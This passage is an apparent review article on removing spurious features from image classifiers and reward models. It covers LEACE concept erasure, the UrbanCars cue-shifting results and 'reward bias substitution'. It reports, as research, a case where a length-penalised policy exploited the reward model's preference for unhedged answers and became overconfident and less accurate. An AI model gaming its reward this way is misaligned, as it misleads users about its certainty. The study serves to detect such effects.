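The experiment also shows that a check on overall erasure can miss information that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. On the data used to compute the edit, a new linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 after LEACE, as the theory requires. On new data, the best classifier without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804. This was lower than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the representations seemed to add no information about the tube. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube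 was still detectable with a score of 0.771.

He and colleagues also tested an older method that subtracts the average difference between the two groups from the representation of every image with a tube. Within each diagnosis, a neural network could then detect the tube more easily than in the unedited representations. The worked example suggests why. Subtracting $(0.6, 1)$ from every long answer moves the good ones to $(0.4, 0)$ and leaves the good short ones at $(1, 0)$, so the quality coordinate now reveals the length.

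The hospital data contain only 170 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, so one of the two directions is based on very few examples. To test the method more widely, He and colleagues used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. In one pair, the task was to detect a smile and the cue was high cheekbones. They used four networks not designed specifically for faces.

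Task-conditional LEACE helped more when the two attributes were more strongly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where $|\beta|$ averaged 0.23, it eliminated about two thirds of the loss on comparisons between faces with and without the cue. In the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Developers can predict the loss from LEACE fairly accurately before making the edit, so they can check whether task-conditional LEACE is worth the extra labels.

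### Who decides what counts as meaning

All these repairs need a label $W$ that represents what the model should judge. In the X-ray data, $W$ recorded whether a lung had collapsed, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In preference data, $W$ is somebody's choice between two answers, and that choice may already contain the bias the developer wants to remove.

Suppose the annotators in the worked example approve every good answer and half of the bad long ones. They then approve 90% of long answers and 20% of short ones, so the association between length and approval is 0.7 instead of 0.6. A method that erases length only within each label would treat the whole 0.7 as legitimate, keeping the annotators' mistake along with the real connection between length and quality.

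In their experiment, Bu and colleagues call a pair of answers length-sensitive if people chose the longer one and length-neutral if they chose the shorter one. This labeling is a weakness because it ignores why people chose the longer answer. The question may have called for detail, the answer may have happened to be correct, or its length may have impressed the annotator. A reward model with higher accuracy on such data is better at predicting the annotators' choices, including any bias in them.

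Contrast pairs give better evidence because they hold the content fixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people usually preferred the structured version of an answer, which is a reason to let a reward model favour structure in similar answers. The result shows that readers like lists, but not that lists help them. Testing that would require a different measure, for example whether people find a fact faster or make fewer mistakes when they follow instructions. For maths and code, a program can check the answer, so people's preference for long solutions doesn't affect the judgement.

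Whether a surface feature carries meaning depends on what the model is for, so even perfect evidence about readers or patients would not settle every case. A system that records treatments should represent chest tubes, even though they are a shortcut for a system that should find untreated collapsed lungs. He and colleagues leave the choice of purpose to whoever authorises the use of the data, and recommend choosing what to erase to suit that purpose. They suggest that erasing race or sex from medical representations would also suppress real differences in how common a disease is. A hospital that wants to prevent discrimination would then have to decide which of those differences its diagnoses should take into account.

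## Does removing one surface feature shift reliance to another?

Training data usually contain several cues that predict the label, but most methods for removing spurious features target one cue at a time. A model that loses one cue might rely more on the content or on the remaining cues. In experiments with image classifiers, reducing errors from one cue has often increased errors from another. The problem may be worse for reward models, because training pushes the policy towards whatever still scores well.

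### Two cues in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars in each class have a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. The background and object vary independently within each class, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

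Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and with methods that use labels for one or both cues. Robust optimisation gives more weight to groups of images with high loss, and subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size. The table gives accuracy for the same mix of images as in training and for images with atypical cues.

| Accuracy on UrbanCars | Training mix | Background atypical | Object atypical | Both atypical |
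|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Robust optimisation, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Robust optimisation, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Robust optimisation, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

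With background labels, both methods made the classifier better at handling atypical backgrounds and much worse at handling atypical objects. Object labels had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on the other.

Losing helpful cues from the background could also explain these figures, even if the classifier relied on the object no more than before. Under ordinary training, a typical background helped the classifier get many pictures with an atypical object right. After subsampling with background labels, accuracy on these pictures is about 56% whether or not the background is typical, as one would expect from a classifier that ignores the background.

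### Errors can move while reliance stays the same

In a simple linear classifier, losing a cue's help is enough to produce the whole effect, as Alavi proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). In one version of the model, cue $j$ has strength $s_j = \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$, where $\rho_j$ is the share of training pictures in which the cue matches the label. The content has a strength $s_c$, defined in the same way. The classifier is right about a picture with intact content when

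$$s_c + \sum_{\text{typical cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{atypical cues}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums include only cues that the developer hasn't removed. To remove a cue, the developer trains on pictures in which it varies at random, for example by pasting each car onto random backgrounds.

Suppose the content has strength 2 and the background and object each have strength 3, roughly the value for a cue that matches the label 95% of the time. A picture with an atypical object and a typical background gets $2+3-3=2$, so the classifier is right. Removing the background cue leaves $2-3=-1$, so the classifier is wrong even though the object's strength is still 3.

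For a picture with two atypical cues, the total rises from −4 to −1. Removing a cue always raises the total for the worst case, so accuracy on the worst group cannot fall in this model. In UrbanCars, accuracy on pictures with two atypical cues also rose with every method that used labels.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. In training, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was atypical for the bird. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was atypical. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue removed, 93.4% without the background cue, 85.8% without the watermark cue and 98.2% without either.

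The drops can be much larger when there are more cues and the content is hard to recognise. In small pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, removing four cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were atypical. In a version with four cues, the theory predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes. But it predicted no change on pictures whose atypical cues had all been removed, and accuracy there fell by 8.5 points, apparently because the network often failed to recognise the animal and the typical cues had made up for it.

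*Peel, Don't Whack* is a preprint by a single author, Alavi, who discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs, design the experiments and write the code. But the UrbanCars results independently show the same pattern.

### When a repair strengthens another cue

A repair could also make another cue more prominent. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every test image, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled many other objects as cartons.

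Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer on pictures repainted in other styles, the usual remedy for reliance on texture. The loss of accuracy on repainted test pictures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but adding the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. They suggest that repainting preserves the watermark or makes it stand out more. The evidence that the watermark's effect grew is weak, however, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the extra six points represent three pictures. The overall accuracy lost to the watermark barely changed, rising from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

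Methods that try to find the cue automatically can also shift reliance from one cue to another. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a final network with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its mistakes mostly reflected the background cue. Giving those mistakes more weight cut the accuracy drop for atypical backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the drop for atypical objects from 11.2 to 13.3. After two passes, the first network relied about equally on the two cues, and the final network's accuracy dropped 23.3 points for atypical backgrounds and 5.3 for atypical objects.

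Treating all the cues together seems to help. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both. Alavi changed both cues in the training pictures and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. Worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0% when an image generator made the edits, partly because many of them failed to change the cue. Both approaches need a fairly complete list of cues.

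### What a policy learns from the remaining reward

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias in a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen because the policy writes new responses and training favours the ones that score well, whereas researchers test an image classifier on existing pictures. For substitution to occur, the surface features have to correlate with one another and carry some information about quality, so that the reward model learns to reward several of them.

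Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training thus makes every response more or less likely according to its whole score, and a feature can become more common because it tends to occur with something the reward favours. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that are normally distributed under $\pi_0$, removing the length term changes the average of feature $\phi_j$ by

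$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c_L}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\phi_j,\,L),$$

where $L$ is length and $c_L$ is its weight in the reward.

In a made-up example, length has weight 1, confidence has weight 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Both features have variance 1 under $\pi_0$, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. Before the correction, training raises average length by 0.75 and leaves average confidence unchanged, because the reward for length lowers confidence by as much as the reward for confidence raises it. After the developer removes the length term, training lowers average length by 0.25 and raises average confidence by 0.5, because the unchanged reward for confidence is no longer offset by the reward for length.

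### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies for each value.

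| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Area under the curve for confidence predicting correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

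Earlier tests of Skywork-Llama-8B support the proposed mechanism. On MMLU, it almost always scored a plain answer higher than a hedged one, even on questions it got wrong. A policy that dropped its hedges would therefore have received a higher score from the reward model and a smaller length penalty.

The experiment does not show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have discouraged useful reasoning before the answer, which would hurt accuracy less on a multiple-choice test.

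It is also unclear how much length bias there was to correct. In Fein and colleagues' maths test, this reward model already tended to give wordy solutions lower scores. If it did the same on the training prompts, the penalty strengthened a bias against length instead of removing one towards it. The penalty's size was fixed and didn't depend on an estimate of the reward model's bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also measured sycophancy, which did not change significantly, although they had some reason to expect that it might. In a separate study, they collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A correlation with length therefore indicates where a shift could happen but does not guarantee one.

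### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by comparing the policy trained with the original reward to the one trained with the corrected reward. They measure the change in true quality and in the average of each spurious feature the correction didn't target.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
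| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO result counts as harmful substitution. A change in either direction matters, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would be a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome less flattery. With real data, averages always shift at least slightly, so one also has to decide how large a change must be to count.

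Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong or that the feature carried real information. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several correction strengths, because a weaker correction will help only if the original was too strong.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. For example, a length correction may succeed when fitted to human judgements but fail when fitted to a language model's.

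### Why a fixed test set cannot separate them

Developers usually judge a corrected reward model by its scores on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score is always enough to distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to ranking accuracy, correlations with length and any combination of such measures, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the test set.

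The formula for $\Delta_j$ shows why. Suppose true quality is accuracy, and a developer removes a reward for length. Whether accuracy and confidence then rise or fall depends on how they correlate with length in the responses of the starting policy:

| Longer responses from the starting policy are | Equally confident | More or less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Success | Contaminated success |
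| More accurate | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The proof constructs four starting policies with different correlations and leaves the test set, the reward model and the correction unchanged. The test set contains responses other than those the policies produce, so its scores are the same in all four cases. The theorem shows only that test scores cannot guarantee the outcome with a particular policy, and they may still help predict it.

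Measures based on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, so training moves the policy further from where it started. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore produce different policies even from the same starting point. Corrections often change the scale of the scores as well as their order.

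Benchmark scores have also proved unreliable in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they also measure true quality and the other spurious features in the responses of both trained policies. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but the theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. Length-controlled AlpacaEval tests a trained policy and estimates quality, but it doesn't show whether confidence or flattery changed.

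### A correction that passed its own test

Length calibration shows how a correction can do well on a fixed collection of responses and fail when a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the observed reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. The method plots the rewards of many responses against their lengths and fits a smooth curve $\hat r(L)$. At each length, it fits a straight line that gives nearby points more weight and outliers less. It then subtracts the curve from the difference between two responses' rewards:

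$$\text{corrected difference} = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r(L_1)-\hat r(L_2)\big].$$

For example, if responses of 100 words average 2 points and responses of 300 words average 3, a 100-word answer that scores 2.4 will rank above a 300-word answer that scores 3.1, because the shorter answer is 0.4 above the average for its length and the longer one is only 0.1 above.

The correction requires no retraining, and applying it to 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with individual changes ranging from −1.0 to 9.2 points. A fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points. When they trained policies on the corrected rewards, length-controlled win rates improved in all four combinations of reward model and language model.

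The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. This fails if longer answers tend to contain more of what people want. The curve also pools responses to different prompts, so subtracting it can penalise longer answers even when the reward model has no length bias within a prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration to the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. On AlpacaEval responses, it almost eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward, but not the correlation within prompts, which ended up negative for all four newer models and stronger than before for three of them. On maths problems from GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation ended up positive for all five models and stronger than before for the four newer ones. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the method wrongly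 gives extra credit for length.

When the reward models picked the best of many answers, the calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate for two of them and raised it for two others. It also lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues found that two of these declines exceeded their allowance for noise. They cannot tell whether the declines reflect overcorrection or substitution, because they did not measure the other spurious features.

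Linear projection, the method Fein and colleagues used, did better in the re-evaluation. On AlpacaEval, it failed only with AllenAI's model. Its effects on untargeted features are also unknown.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reports enough to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for Huang and colleagues' calibration and linear projection, only the re-evaluation showed this. Another 12 tested a trained policy or its equivalent and reported an improvement, but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, even though a length penalty could easily affect it.

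The survey shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how often substitution happened. Many of the methods may have worked well. The standard is also demanding, since a paper can fail to meet it despite showing a real improvement in quality.

The direct evidence for harmful substitution in language models comes mainly from the GRPO experiment, which used one small policy and one reward model. A larger policy, or a reward model that clearly favours length, might behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues tracked only the features they chose, and they compared only averages. A policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones would show no change on average.

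The re-evaluation was not independent either, because Lamparth and Fein, who led the work on linear projection, also co-wrote "Reward Bias Substitution". They do report a case where their own method failed, but another group should repeat the comparison with Huang and colleagues' calibration.

### How to test a correction

The protocol that Lamparth and colleagues recommend is useful even if harmful substitution turns out to be rare:

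1. List the spurious features to track. They suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
2. Use the original and corrected reward models to train a policy briefly or to select the best of many responses. Compare the results for correctness and for every feature on the list.
3. Repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families.
4. Report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards.
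5. Compute the correction from differences between responses to the same prompt, so that an offset shared by all of them has no effect.

Training each of two starting policies with each of two reward models takes at least four runs, and more to estimate the variation between runs. Selecting the best of many responses takes less compute, but it can only find responses the starting policy already writes, so it may miss changes that appear after longer training.

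A correction that passes has not measurably shifted reliance to other features on the list, but the policy could have come to exploit a feature that nobody measured. An automated search like Ravuru and Srivastava's could suggest more features to track, though it would miss most forms of flattery and overconfidence.
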